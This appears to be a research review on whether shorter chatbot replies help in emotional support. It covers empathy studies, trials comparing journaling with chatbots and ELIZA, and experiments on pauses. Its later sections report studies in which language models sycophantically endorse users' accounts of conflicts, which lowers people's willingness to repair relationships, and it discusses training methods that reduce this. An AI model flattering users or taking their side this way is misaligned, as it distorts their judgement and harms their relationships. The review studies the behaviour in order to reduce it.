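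Llama's replies were more than a third shorter than the human ones and still got higher empathy ratings. The rating differences (d = 0.37 to 0.45) mean that a randomly chosen model reply had about a 61% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human one. So a model's reply doesn't have to be longer than a person's to be rated more empathic. GPT-4 Turbo's replies weren't longer than the human ones either, although they went far over the 150-word limit in its prompt.

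This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, but the researchers didn't vary length on its own. The people who wrote 234 words may have rambled, and they might have scored better with half as many. The comparison also covers only fairly long replies, so we can't infer that people would rate "That sounds hard" as highly as a sympathetic paragraph.

Ratings also depend on who receives the reply. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, only people who had wanted to talk to an AI rated its longer messages as more empathetic than the human listeners' short ones. People who rate a chatbot's replies highly may still not want its support. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated language models' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists', yet still preferred human therapists.

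The most thorough reply does not always win. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked nine models through head-to-head contests in emotional conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the best at recognising emotions but came last in the Chinese conversations and eighth in the English ones. The paper describes a "solution-output mode", in which a model offers stock sympathy and then a list of options.

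In one Chinese example, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings and moved on to ways of communicating with him. Doubao, the ByteDance model that ranked first in Chinese, asked whether she had felt as if something were stuck in her chest when she forced a smile through dinner. It also stated what she had only implied, that he could remember a colleague's occasion but not her most important day.

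Doubao's reply was not minimal, and it attributed feelings to the woman that she hadn't mentioned, which would have been a mistake if she didn't have them. But it responded to her particular story, much as the attentive listeners did in the experiments by Bavelas and colleagues. The ranking also depended on what the judges were looking for. GPT-5 came second in English on helping someone regulate their emotions, so its solutions could count in its favour.

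Lv and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback rewards the outward form of empathy more than an understanding of the person, but they didn't test this. The raters recruited by Gueorguieva and by Hatch were reading about other people's troubles and had nothing more to say about them. Someone halfway through telling a story might resent a long reply that an onlooker would admire. To test the effect of length directly, researchers could have a model write the same reply in 15, 60 and 150 words, then ask the people who sent the messages to rate each version.

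## What happens when quieter systems are tested against more talkative ones?

Researchers have mostly tested quieter systems indirectly. They compared a chatbot with a journal or with ELIZA, or they changed when a machine spoke, so "less" means something different in each experiment. None of the experiments described here gave people the same support in fewer words.

### Chatting and journaling

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared talking to a chatbot with writing in a journal, which gives no reply. In the journaling group, 193 American adults wrote entries on topics such as gratitude, guilt and a time when they had felt very low. They spent about a minute on each topic and then rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Another 334 adults each discussed three topics with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4. They spent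 about five minutes on each and gave the same rating afterwards.

On nine of the twelve topics that both groups covered, people were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling. The gap was largest on the most painful topics. The researchers ranked the topics by how happy the journal writers felt afterwards, from gratitude at the top to hurt feelings at the bottom. The chatbot's advantage grew by about 1.4 points with each step down, or roughly 16 points from top to bottom.

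To explain this, they had another copy of GPT-4 score the emotional tone of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot's tone tended to follow the user's but was usually more positive. On painful topics, the users' own messages became more positive as the conversation went on. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts happiness from the tone of the user's messages alone:

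change in happiness = 2.20 × (first − 5) + 0.55 × (middle − first) + 0.97 × (last − first)

The formula measures the first message by how far it is from 5, the neutral score. It measures the last message and the average of the middle ones by how far they have moved from the first. Suppose someone's first message about a family quarrel scores 2, the middle ones average 4 and the last scores 6. If we read the weights as points of happiness, the formula gives −6.6 + 1.1 + 3.9 = −1.6. A journal entry that scores 2 has only the first term, −6.6, so chatting scores five points higher.

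By this measure, people count as feeling better if they write more cheerfully at the end of a conversation than at the start. A conversation that drifted from a user's quarrel with a sister to next summer's holiday could score as well as one in which the user came to understand the sister. Heffner and colleagues acknowledge that steering people towards positive content might distract them from deeper therapeutic work.

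The experiment is also a weak test of writing. The journal entries averaged 12 words, compared with about 500 per session in the trial by Rude and colleagues. The ratings were immediate, so they measured expressive writing at its worst, before any benefit appears.

Heffner and colleagues don't report randomly assigning people to chat or to write in a journal. The chatbot group was older (average age 45, compared with 37) and had a smaller share of women (43%, compared with 62%). The researchers also excluded 48 of the 382 people who started in the chatbot group, for not completing all three conversations or for giving the same happiness rating every time, so some people who disliked the chatbot may be missing. Still, the groups seem to have started out alike, since people's first messages to the chatbot were about as long and as gloomy as the journal entries on the same topics. The chatbot's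 larger advantage on painful topics also held after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and depression.

*AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024) describes a better-matched comparison by Meilan Hu and colleagues. They asked 150 students in Singapore to vent about a recent irritation in two sessions a week apart. In one, the students wrote in a Word document for ten minutes. In the other, they told a chatbot about it as if texting a friend. The researchers randomised the order, and because every student did both, differences between people can't explain the result.

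The students reported less anger and frustration after the chatbot than after the document. They reported no less sadness or loneliness, and they felt no better supported by other people. The task may explain the lack of an effect on sadness, since few people are sad about an irritation. But someone whose sister hasn't spoken to them for four months is probably sad and lonely as well as angry, and this experiment gives little reason to think that a chatbot would ease the sadness or loneliness more than writing would.

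Both experiments compared a full conversation with none. In *I wrote as if I were telling a story*, Park, Thieme and colleagues tested something in between. They built two versions of Diarybot, a chatbot for expressive writing. The Responsive version followed up on what people wrote, while the Basic version only gave them somewhere to write. Thirty people took part for four days, with a Google document as the baseline.

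Diarybot encouraged people to write in the form of a story. They found it relatively easy to write and express emotion with the Basic version, while the Responsive version guided their self-reflection. Having something to address, even a program that doesn't follow up, may change how people write. That would matter if turning an experience into a story is what helps. But Park and colleagues studied what it was like to write this way, and a study of 30 people is far too small to detect health benefits as small as those in the expressive writing trials.

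### Newer chatbots against ELIZA

ELIZA's brief replies make it a convenient comparison for newer chatbots. *Manage Your Life Online* (Bird, Mansell and colleagues, 2018) compared it with MYLO, a program that picks out key terms in what people write and asks questions meant to help them see a problem differently. MYLO imitates the method of levels, a therapy in which the therapist asks open questions and focuses more on how clients are thinking than on what they say.

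The researchers randomly assigned 171 students and staff at two English universities, all distressed by a problem, to one session with either program. In *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*, Bennion, Hardy and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with 112 older adults, aged 69 on average, and made the two programs look the same on screen. In both trials, people rated their distress about the problem from 0 to 10.

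| Trial | Program | People | Distress before | Distress straight after | Distress two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues | MYLO | 85 | 6.42 | 5.12 | 4.29 |
| Bird and colleagues | ELIZA | 86 | 6.34 | 5.47 | 4.78 |
| Bennion and colleagues | MYLO | 47 | 6.17 | 3.68 | 3.21 |
| Bennion and colleagues | ELIZA | 47 | 6.02 | 4.45 | 4.23 |

In the first trial, distress fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. But people rated MYLO as more helpful and, straight after the session, were more likely to feel it had helped resolve their problem. The ELIZA group narrowed that gap in problem resolution over the next two weeks. In the second trial, the MYLO group was about one point less distressed after two weeks, a difference at the threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The groups didn't differ on problem resolution or on symptoms of depression,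 anxiety and stress. An earlier pilot with 48 students, *Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)* (2014), also found no difference in symptoms, according to Bennion and colleagues.

These trials can't show that the two programs work equally well. A rough calculation from Bird's averages puts the true difference straight after the session between 0.4 points in ELIZA's favour and 1.1 points in MYLO's. The follow-up figures are even less certain, because only 67 of the 171 people answered the questionnaire two weeks later, and the researchers reused the score from straight after the session for the rest.

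MYLO isn't very talkative either. In the sample conversations that Bird and colleagues print, its replies average 12 words after the opening line, and ELIZA's average 8. Neither program gives advice in these samples, but they ask different kinds of questions. When a user whose mother is ill mentions feeling helpless, MYLO asks why this is important to them, whereas ELIZA asks about the family in general when a user mentions their mother. MYLO's users also stayed longer than ELIZA's, with 13 minutes compared to 5 in the first trial and 24 compared to 15 in the second.

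It's unclear how much either program helped, because no group in these trials went without one. Bird and colleagues also used a questionnaire about symptoms over the past seven days, and during a single session the average total fell from 34.6 to 29.2 in the MYLO group and from 30.3 to 25.6 in the ELIZA group. A ten-minute conversation can't change how people felt over the previous week, so they must have rated the same week differently the second time, perhaps because their mood had lifted or because they expected to have improved. The same could explain part of the fall in distress.

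According to Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, Laura Eltahawy and colleagues compared ELIZA with Woebot, a more elaborate 2017 chatbot that checks in with people every day and guides them through exercises adapted from cognitive behavioural therapy. Other participants kept a journal in the app Daylio or read educational material about depression. The researchers recruited 120 students who said they had anxiety or depression, but only 65 provided complete data after two weeks.

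On average, people improved, and the researchers detected no difference between the four groups in depression, anxiety or mood. ELIZA's users improved significantly on all four measures and Woebot's only on anxiety, but a significant change in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Because the largest groups had only 18 people each, the experiment was likely to detect a difference between two groups only if it was nearly a standard deviation, which is several times the benefit that most reviews found for expressive writing. It could have missed a moderate advantage for either Woebot or ELIZA.

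### Pauses, "uh-huh" and restatements

A system can also say less by pausing. To find out when counsellors pause, Jiang and colleagues classified 289 moments from ten videos of counselling conversations. In 29% of them, the counsellor answered a request for information immediately. In just 2%, the counsellor stayed quiet with someone who was overwhelmed, sometimes for as long as 16 seconds.

The researchers built a chatbot that chose between such responses, and randomly assigned 25 people to it and 25 to a version that always replied as fast as it could. Everyone read two short stories, one about a career problem and one about a problem in a romantic relationship, and played the main character, asking for help with one problem and then the other.

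In the career conversation, people who used the pausing chatbot rated its listening at 5.74 out of 7, compared with 5.05 for the one that replied immediately. They also trusted it more to care about them (5.45 compared with 4.73). In the relationship conversation, which is closer to the quarrel with the sister, neither difference was statistically significant. The study also reports that people disclosed more to the pausing chatbot.

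The versions differed in more than their pauses. During a pause, the screen showed messages such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly", while the immediate version showed only "Thinking..." or "Answering...". The pausing chatbot also had extra instructions about what to say, and it could lead an overwhelmed user through deep breaths. Jiang and colleagues compared the wording of the two chatbots' replies by computer and found no overall difference in meaning, but an average over hundreds of replies could miss a shift from advising to asking. The pausing chatbot also took some initiative despite its slow pace, writing after a minute without a message to say it was still there.

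One participant found the advice more convincing because it came slowly, as though the chatbot had been thinking carefully. But the program had added the delay, and both versions used the same language model, GPT-4o. A pause may therefore make advice more persuasive without improving it. Other participants found the slowness frustrating.

*A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025) came closer to testing minimal responses. A robot with an expressive face asked people nine questions, from whether they would like to be famous to what their most terrible memory was. For 20 people, it only asked the questions. For another 20, it also made sounds such as "uh-huh" and "oh no..." while they spoke. For the last 20, it did both and then restated their answers in an accepting way, in about 28 words on average and without asking follow-up questions.

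| Outcome | Questions only | With "uh-huh" and "oh no..." | With restatements as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the robot listened (1–4) | 2.45 | 2.60 | 3.40 |
| Amount said by the participant (median utterances) | 249 | 499.5 | 625.5 |
| Facial expressiveness (0–100, median) | 17 | 44 | 43 |

The small sounds made people's faces more expressive but didn't make the robot seem a significantly better listener. One person who heard them called the robot's comments awkward and thought it hadn't really paid attention. People who heard restatements rated the robot's listening higher than either other group did. They also said significantly more than people who heard only the questions. People who heard the sounds without restatements said an amount in between, which didn't differ significantly from either group.

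This supports choosing a reflection over "I see" when a reply has to be short. But the restatements were more validating as well as longer, and the researchers didn't measure mood. They found no significant differences in how empathic the robot seemed or how close people felt to it. People who feel that a machine listens well don't necessarily feel attached to it, at least after one conversation.

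### Suggesting words or asking questions

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the work an AI did while 401 people wrote about gratitude for at least 15 minutes. Some wrote a letter to a person they appreciated, and others reflected on the good things in their lives. In the co-writing groups, the AI offered to continue the text whenever the writer paused for about a second. After "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me." In the other groups, the AI wrote none of the text but asked a reflective question when the writer requested one or had stopped for 20 seconds.

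Positive feelings increased more with co-writing. The balance of positive over negative feelings improved by 0.83 to 1.55 points with co-writing, but stayed the same or fell slightly with questions. This is a small difference on a scale that normally runs from −24 to 24. Life satisfaction and gratitude rose in all the groups, and the type of AI help made no significant difference to either.

Writers who received questions felt that the text belonged more to them and less to the AI. In the co-writing groups, those who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership and control, though they may have accepted more because they cared less about the text. Some people didn't notice the questions, which would weaken any benefit.

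The experiment studied writing about gratitude, and its findings may not all apply to writing about distress. A suggested phrase can make it easier to thank one's father, but a suggested explanation for a sister's silence may be wrong. The finding about ownership may apply better, because people who write about distress are also trying to work something out for themselves. Everyone in the experiment had help from an AI, so the results can't show whether either kind of help was better than none.

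### Better by the end of the session

| Study | Quieter condition | More talkative or active condition | Last measurement | Advantage of the more talkative or active condition | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heffner and colleagues | Journal | GPT-4 chatbot | Same session | Greater happiness | Time per topic, make-up of the groups |
| Hu's experiment, reported by Dolan | Document | Chatbot | Same session | Less anger and frustration | Back-and-forth, sympathetic replies |
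| Park and colleagues | Basic Diarybot | Responsive Diarybot | Four days | More guidance for reflection | Follow-up and its content |
| Bird and colleagues | ELIZA | MYLO | Two weeks | Rated more helpful | Type of question, time spent |
| Bennion and colleagues | ELIZA | MYLO | Two weeks | Slightly less distress | Type of question, time spent |
| Eltahawy's trial, reported by Mad in America | ELIZA or journal | Woebot | Two weeks | None detected | Exercises, daily check-ins |
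| Jiang and colleagues | Pauses | Immediate replies | Same session | None in the ratings | Instructions, on-screen messages |
| Tran and colleagues | "Uh-huh" and "oh no..." | The same, plus restatements | Same session | Seemed to listen better | Validation |
| Bui and colleagues | Reflective questions | Suggested text | Same session | More positive feelings | Speed and visibility of the help |

In all three experiments that measured mood or happiness within a session, the system that contributed more did better. The evidence at two weeks is much weaker, with a slight advantage for MYLO in one trial and no clear advantage in the others. The benefit of a talkative system may fade, as Rimé's distinction between relief and recovery would predict. But the same-day experiments used recent AI, while the two-week trials used older programs that had less to offer, so we can't tell whether the difference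 comes from time or from the technology.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI emotional support with a similar pattern. It found short-term benefits for depression and anxiety but no significant long-term benefit, and most of the trials didn't follow people beyond eight weeks. Trials with longer interaction tended to show larger effects, which is a reason not to simply cut conversations short. But this correlation doesn't show that longer interaction caused the larger effects, and a long interaction can consist of brief replies.

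Larger and longer experiments don't necessarily test the length of the AI's replies either. The month-long trial that Shi and colleagues describe had 981 participants, but it varied whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about.

### A trial that would isolate brevity

Users of a chatbot in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) suggested that it give shorter replies and ask fewer questions at once. To find out whether these changes would help them, researchers would need to separate the effect of a reply's length from the effect of what it does, such as asking questions.

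The replies to the funeral message could serve as models for a trial with four groups. One group would receive reflections, another long neutral replies, and a third the usual long replies with interpretation and advice. The fourth group would write about the same problems for the same length of time but receive no replies.

Comparing the reflections with the long neutral replies would show the effect of length, as far as it can be separated from content. Comparing the two kinds of long reply would show the effect of what chatbots usually add, provided the researchers kept the word counts equal. Comparing the reflections with no reply would show whether a short answer is worth giving.

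The same language model should write every reply. Before each neutral reply appears, a second model should check that it contains no advice, opinion or new question, and people should check a sample of these judgements. All replies should appear after the same delay, since longer text takes longer to generate and Jiang's results suggest that people read meaning into a pause. The researchers would have to tell the last group that nobody will answer, but they wouldn't need to tell the other participants that reply lengths differ from person to person.

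Participants could write about a real problem of their own for 15 minutes, three times a week for a month. Someone who receives long replies will spend more of that time reading, so the researchers should measure how much each person writes. If shorter replies lead people to write more, that might be one way they help.

Mood at the end of each session would be worth recording, but the main outcome should be how distressing the problem still is three months later, with another check at six months. The researchers should also ask the five brooding questions and find out whether people have done anything about the problem, such as speaking to the person they fell out with.

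Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups at the usual threshold, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a small effect of d = 0.2 would require 392 people per group at follow-up. If people dropped out as often as they did in Bird's trial, researchers would have to recruit about 1,000 per group, or 4,000 across the four groups. If they stayed as reliably as Bennion's older adults, a total of 1,900 would be enough. Testing whether brevity works less well for people who brood than for others would require about four times as many participants, if that difference were also 0.2 and half the participants were brooders.

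The researchers should also decide in advance how much worse short replies could be before the loss mattered. A designer who hopes that brevity will reduce dependence only needs to show that short replies relieve distress almost as well as long ones, say no more than 0.2 standard deviations worse. A small trial that finds no significant difference can't rule out a larger loss, so the ELIZA trials don't settle the matter.

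A company that already runs a chatbot could test this more cheaply by inviting users to join a trial and randomly assigning shorter replies to some of them. The trial would include people who confide in chatbots of their own accord, instead of volunteers asked to discuss a problem on schedule. But the company would have to survey them months later, because its records would mainly show which replies kept people typing.

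## Would saying less make an AI less sycophantic?

Saying less gives a chatbot fewer chances to take the user's side. Cutting the long reply about the funeral to "I'm so sorry" would remove its theory about the sister. If each opinion in a reply had an independent 20% chance of unfairly favouring the user, a reply with five opinions would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of containing at least one that did.

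This calculation assumes that the opinions in a reply are independent and that shortening removes them at random. Both assumptions are doubtful. If a reply opens by calling the sister unfair, its later sentences will probably agree. And a chatbot that has to be brief may leave out the qualifications before the verdict.

### More verdicts or kinder ones?

The argument also assumes that chatbots are sycophantic because they give too many opinions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the replies that took a clear position, compared with 39% for replies written by people.

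The models took a clear position in about 28% of their replies, compared with 32% of human replies, according to counts in an earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They differed from people in which side they took, so a chatbot that took a clear position half as often would still favour the user in most of those replies.

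Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had ruled against the poster in every case. The researchers told the models to print only the forum's abbreviation for "at fault" or "not at fault", and stopped them after two tokens (fragments of text). Under these limits, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time. When they could answer at any length, they endorsed the poster 56% of the time.

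The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the longer answers counted only if they took a clear position, while models limited to an abbreviation couldn't abstain. Still, the models were nearly as sycophantic when they answered with a single abbreviation as when they wrote a full reply.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

To test how such verdicts affect people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single reply. In one dispute, a man tells his parents at a Christmas gathering at his brother's home that his wife is pregnant. His brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. In the sycophantic reply, the AI clears the man of blame and praises his caution. In the other, it accuses him of being inconsiderate. The replies are 105 and 110 words long, so length explains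 little of any difference in their effects.

In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Both versions had to be polite and empathic, and could suggest a next step only if the user asked about one.

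The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic AI than with the disapproving one. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
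| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants rated how far they were in the right at about 5.2 out of 7 on average after talking to the sycophantic version, and about 4.2 after talking to the non-sycophantic one. Their willingness to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour averaged about 4.4 after the sycophantic version and 4.9 after the other. The effects were smaller than in the imagined disputes, probably because people already have views about their own quarrels, but they followed just one short conversation.

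The sycophantic chatbot had this effect without volunteering any advice, so leaving the next step to the user doesn't prevent sycophancy. A cooler tone doesn't prevent it either. In the first experiment, a machine-like reply swayed people's judgement of the dispute as much as one written like a close friend's.

The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and fewer than 10% of its messages raised how that person might see things. These omissions were part of its sycophancy, and shorter replies wouldn't correct them.

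These experiments compared an agreeing AI with a condemning one, so they can't show what happens when an AI does neither. This is a large limitation, because some of the difference in the table may come from the condemning AI making people doubt themselves.

### Removing the affirmation

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophantic and neutral versions of GPT-4o, giving both the same instructions on tone and format. For each neutral reply, the researchers had the model write a draft without telling it to take a side, then had it remove any validating or affirming language.

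The second step probably shortened the drafts, although the paper's main text doesn't give reply lengths. The neutral AI also had to present several points of view, which makes replies longer, so it is like a chatbot whose designer has removed the approval and kept much of the rest.

In one experiment, 391 people each had one conversation about a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then rated the support they received. The sycophantic AI scored higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making people feel good about themselves (d = 0.73), but not for information. In another experiment, with 592 people, those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem (d = 0.18), and felt less need to talk about it further (d = 0.26).

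Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it. People who used the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. But they didn't spend less time with other people.

The sycophantic AI affected people's judgement much less than Cheng's results might suggest. Over the three weeks, people who used it were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less.

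Perhaps people took the neutral AI's lack of criticism as approval. Or perhaps agreement has little effect on people who already believe they are right, and it was the criticism that changed minds in Cheng's experiments. In either case, a chatbot that merely stops agreeing may not do much to help users see their own part in a quarrel.

### How a few words can take sides

Like "You did nothing wrong", the five-word reply "She was cruel to you" settles the quarrel on one person's account. A longer reply can avoid this and still bring in the sister's point of view:

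"It makes sense that four months of silence hurts. I can't tell you whether you did anything wrong, because I don't know what you said about the eulogy. She was burying her father that day too, and she may have heard your remark differently from how you meant it. None of that means you were at fault, or that she's right to stay silent."

This reply is 64 words long. It validates the hurt and suggests how the sister may have felt without claiming to know her motives. A 20-word limit would cut most of that but still leave enough words for the accusation.

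A chatbot can also take sides when it reflects back what a user has said. "Your sister has cut you off over one remark" treats the remark as the whole cause and hints that the sister overreacted, even though it sounds like a faithful summary. The user said only that she walked out after the remark. "Four months on, you still can't tell whether you did something wrong" is safer because it describes the user's own uncertainty, which the user knows firsthand. A chatbot that reflects what people say about themselves has less opportunity to endorse what they say about others.

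The harder problem is that people can take silence as agreement. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often interpreted "neutral" replies as implicitly affirming. If someone writes "I've decided to cut her off, how should I tell her?" and the chatbot drafts a polite message, it has treated the decision as settled without expressing an opinion of it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes a similar complaint from a Reddit user with health anxiety. ChatGPT had supplied statistics about illnesses without questioning the request, and the user was left spiralling.

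How much silence implies depends on what the user expects. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they were in the wrong. They expect the chatbot to object 80% of the time if they were, and never if they weren't. When no objection comes, they should raise the probability that they were in the right to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

If users expect the chatbot never to judge anyone, they learn nothing from its silence, and the probability stays at 50%. A client may know that a therapist in Rogers's tradition withholds judgement on principle, but someone who has just asked a chatbot to assess their CV has less reason to expect the same of the chatbot.

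A chatbot can correct this impression briefly, for example by saying "I can't tell. I've only heard your side." Avoiding sycophancy therefore doesn't always require a long reply. But this short reply doesn't offer another way of seeing the quarrel, and fairly explaining why the sister might have been hurt takes longer.

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, tested more directly whether making fewer judgements reduces sycophancy. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B to prefer neutral replies. It then took a clear position on only 0.6% of statements about harmful actions, compared with 15.7% for the original model. Yet it still often comforted users and accepted their version of events. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model gave no opinion on the cheating but told the user that their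 feelings were valid and that the episode didn't define their worth.

No real users rated these replies, so users might not have taken them as approval. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also count emotional validation against the neutral model. That makes sense when someone describes harm they have done, but it would be too strict for the message about the funeral.

### Comfort without agreement

Chatbots may be able to become less sycophantic without giving up comfort. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found in *What Users Cannot See* that comforting users and agreeing with them are almost unrelated. They had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, three times each: once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for nine behaviours, which fell into three groups: soothing the user,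 offering another way of seeing the situation, and endorsing the user's interpretation or moral judgement.

The correlation between soothing and endorsing was only 0.04. The friend and therapist roles both made the replies more soothing, but the friend role also made them endorse the user more and offer fewer new perspectives, while the therapist role did the reverse. The instructions for the two roles differed by only a few words and didn't specify a length. This is good evidence that a designer can reduce agreement without reducing warmth.

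But users may not notice the difference. Two clinically trained raters checked a sample of replies for endorsement. Ordinary raters, deciding the same question by majority vote, caught only 60% of the cases that both trained raters had identified. They also found the friend's and therapist's replies about equally helpful and desirable. A company that relies on user ratings could therefore miss sycophancy, much as automatic graders can reward needlessly long replies. But Chi and colleagues measured what the replies contained and how people rated them, and didn't test which replies did people more good.

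People can recognise sycophancy when it is blatant. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to conflicts at five levels of validation:

| Level | How the reply treats the user's view |
|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or criticises it |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it |
| Affirmative | Supports it mildly and within limits |
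| Sycophantic | Sides with the user and praises them |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses it completely and glorifies the user |

About 500 people rated replies to personal conflicts and another 500 rated replies to conflicts at work. Perceived sycophancy rose with each level, especially between affirmative and sycophantic. People trusted the AI most and thought it most competent when its replies were neutral or affirmative, and both ratings fell when it began to flatter. Warmth ratings also generally peaked at the affirmative level, but in personal relationship conflicts they rose again for the most extravagant replies.

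This seems to contradict Cheng's finding that people trust a sycophantic AI more. But Cheng's participants compared it with an AI that told them they were wrong, and critical replies weren't the most trusted in Yu and Rau's experiment either. The flattery was probably also easier to spot in Yu and Rau's replies, which Gemini wrote to exaggerate it. People may also want agreement less when they are reading about someone else's dispute. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people discuss their own situations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

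Yu and Rau's results suggest that a designer doesn't have to choose between flattery and a blank response. Mild validation seems to reduce trust only slightly, and it may add warmth. Yu and Rau don't give reply lengths for the five levels, so their results can't show whether a shorter affirmative reply would work as well.

### Changing the verdict

Some remedies try to change what the model says rather than how much it says. The simplest is to add an instruction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that adding "Be critical" to a user's message worked surprisingly well. With it, Qwen3-8B took a clear position on 51% of harmful statements, up from 16%. But models given such instructions often failed to engage with what the user had asked. Warning users is less promising. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a study in which labels disclosing that an AI was sycophantic changed how people saw it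 but didn't reliably reduce its influence on their judgement.

Another approach is to change the model's assumptions about what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to describe the people behind requests for personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. The researchers located patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to such assumptions, and reduced sycophancy by adjusting those patterns. They also found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person. A chatbot that offers comfort like a friend may therefore be misjudging what the user wants.

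The most developed remedy is Pluralistic Preference Optimization, a training method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. For each message about a conflict, a frozen copy of the model lists other people with a stake in it and keeps the three most relevant. For the funeral, these might be the sister, the mother and an aunt. The model being trained writes ten possible replies, some from those people's points of view. The frozen copy then plays each person in turn, including the user, and accepts or vetoes every reply. Finally, the researchers train the model to prefer replies that everyone accepted over those that anyone vetoed.

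Training Qwen3-8B reduced the share of Reddit posters it said were not in the wrong from 75.0% to 34.1%, on posts where readers had judged that the poster was. It also reduced the model's endorsement of harmful actions from 34.4% to 3.4%. The trained model gave more opinions as it improved, taking a clear position on 85.5% of the harmful statements, over five times as often as the original.

The method can also make a model too harsh. When readers had judged that a poster was not at fault, the trained model was more likely than the untrained one to blame the poster. Its verdicts were still better overall, but a mistaken accusation could seriously harm someone in distress. In Lepore's first film experiment, invalidating listeners weakened the benefit of talking. Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma or isolation seek affirmation from chatbots, and a false accusation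 would presumably hurt them most.

The method is also a poor fit for the message about the funeral. The frozen copy first classifies a reply as endorsing the user or pushing back, then vetoes or allows it. The best answer to this user does neither, because nobody can tell from 41 words who was at fault. Simulating the sister may help the model take her point of view into account, but all its information about her comes from the user. A chatbot that stated her simulated objections as fact would still be inventing an account of what happened.

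Saying less reduces sycophancy most when the AI agrees less with the user's account of other people. Shortening a response removes that agreement only by chance. The AI can still validate the user's feelings.

Developers can test for this kind of agreement by giving a chatbot both sides of the same quarrel. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with pairs of posts, and their method reduced the share of pairs in which the model found neither narrator at fault from 62.9% to 26.6%. In the funeral example, the second message might read: "My sibling criticised the eulogy in front of everyone at Dad's funeral, and now I can't face picking up the phone." If the chatbot tells each sibling that the other was cruel, it is sycophantic, even if its replies are short.

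## Would saying less make people less dependent?

Researchers can look for sycophancy in a chatbot's replies, but dependence develops in the user over weeks or months. They usually measure dependence by asking people whether they feel sad when their conversations with the AI end (separation distress), and whether they want to take problems to it and whether they act on its advice (reliance). Researchers also ask whom people would prefer to confide in, and they count the minutes people spend chatting.

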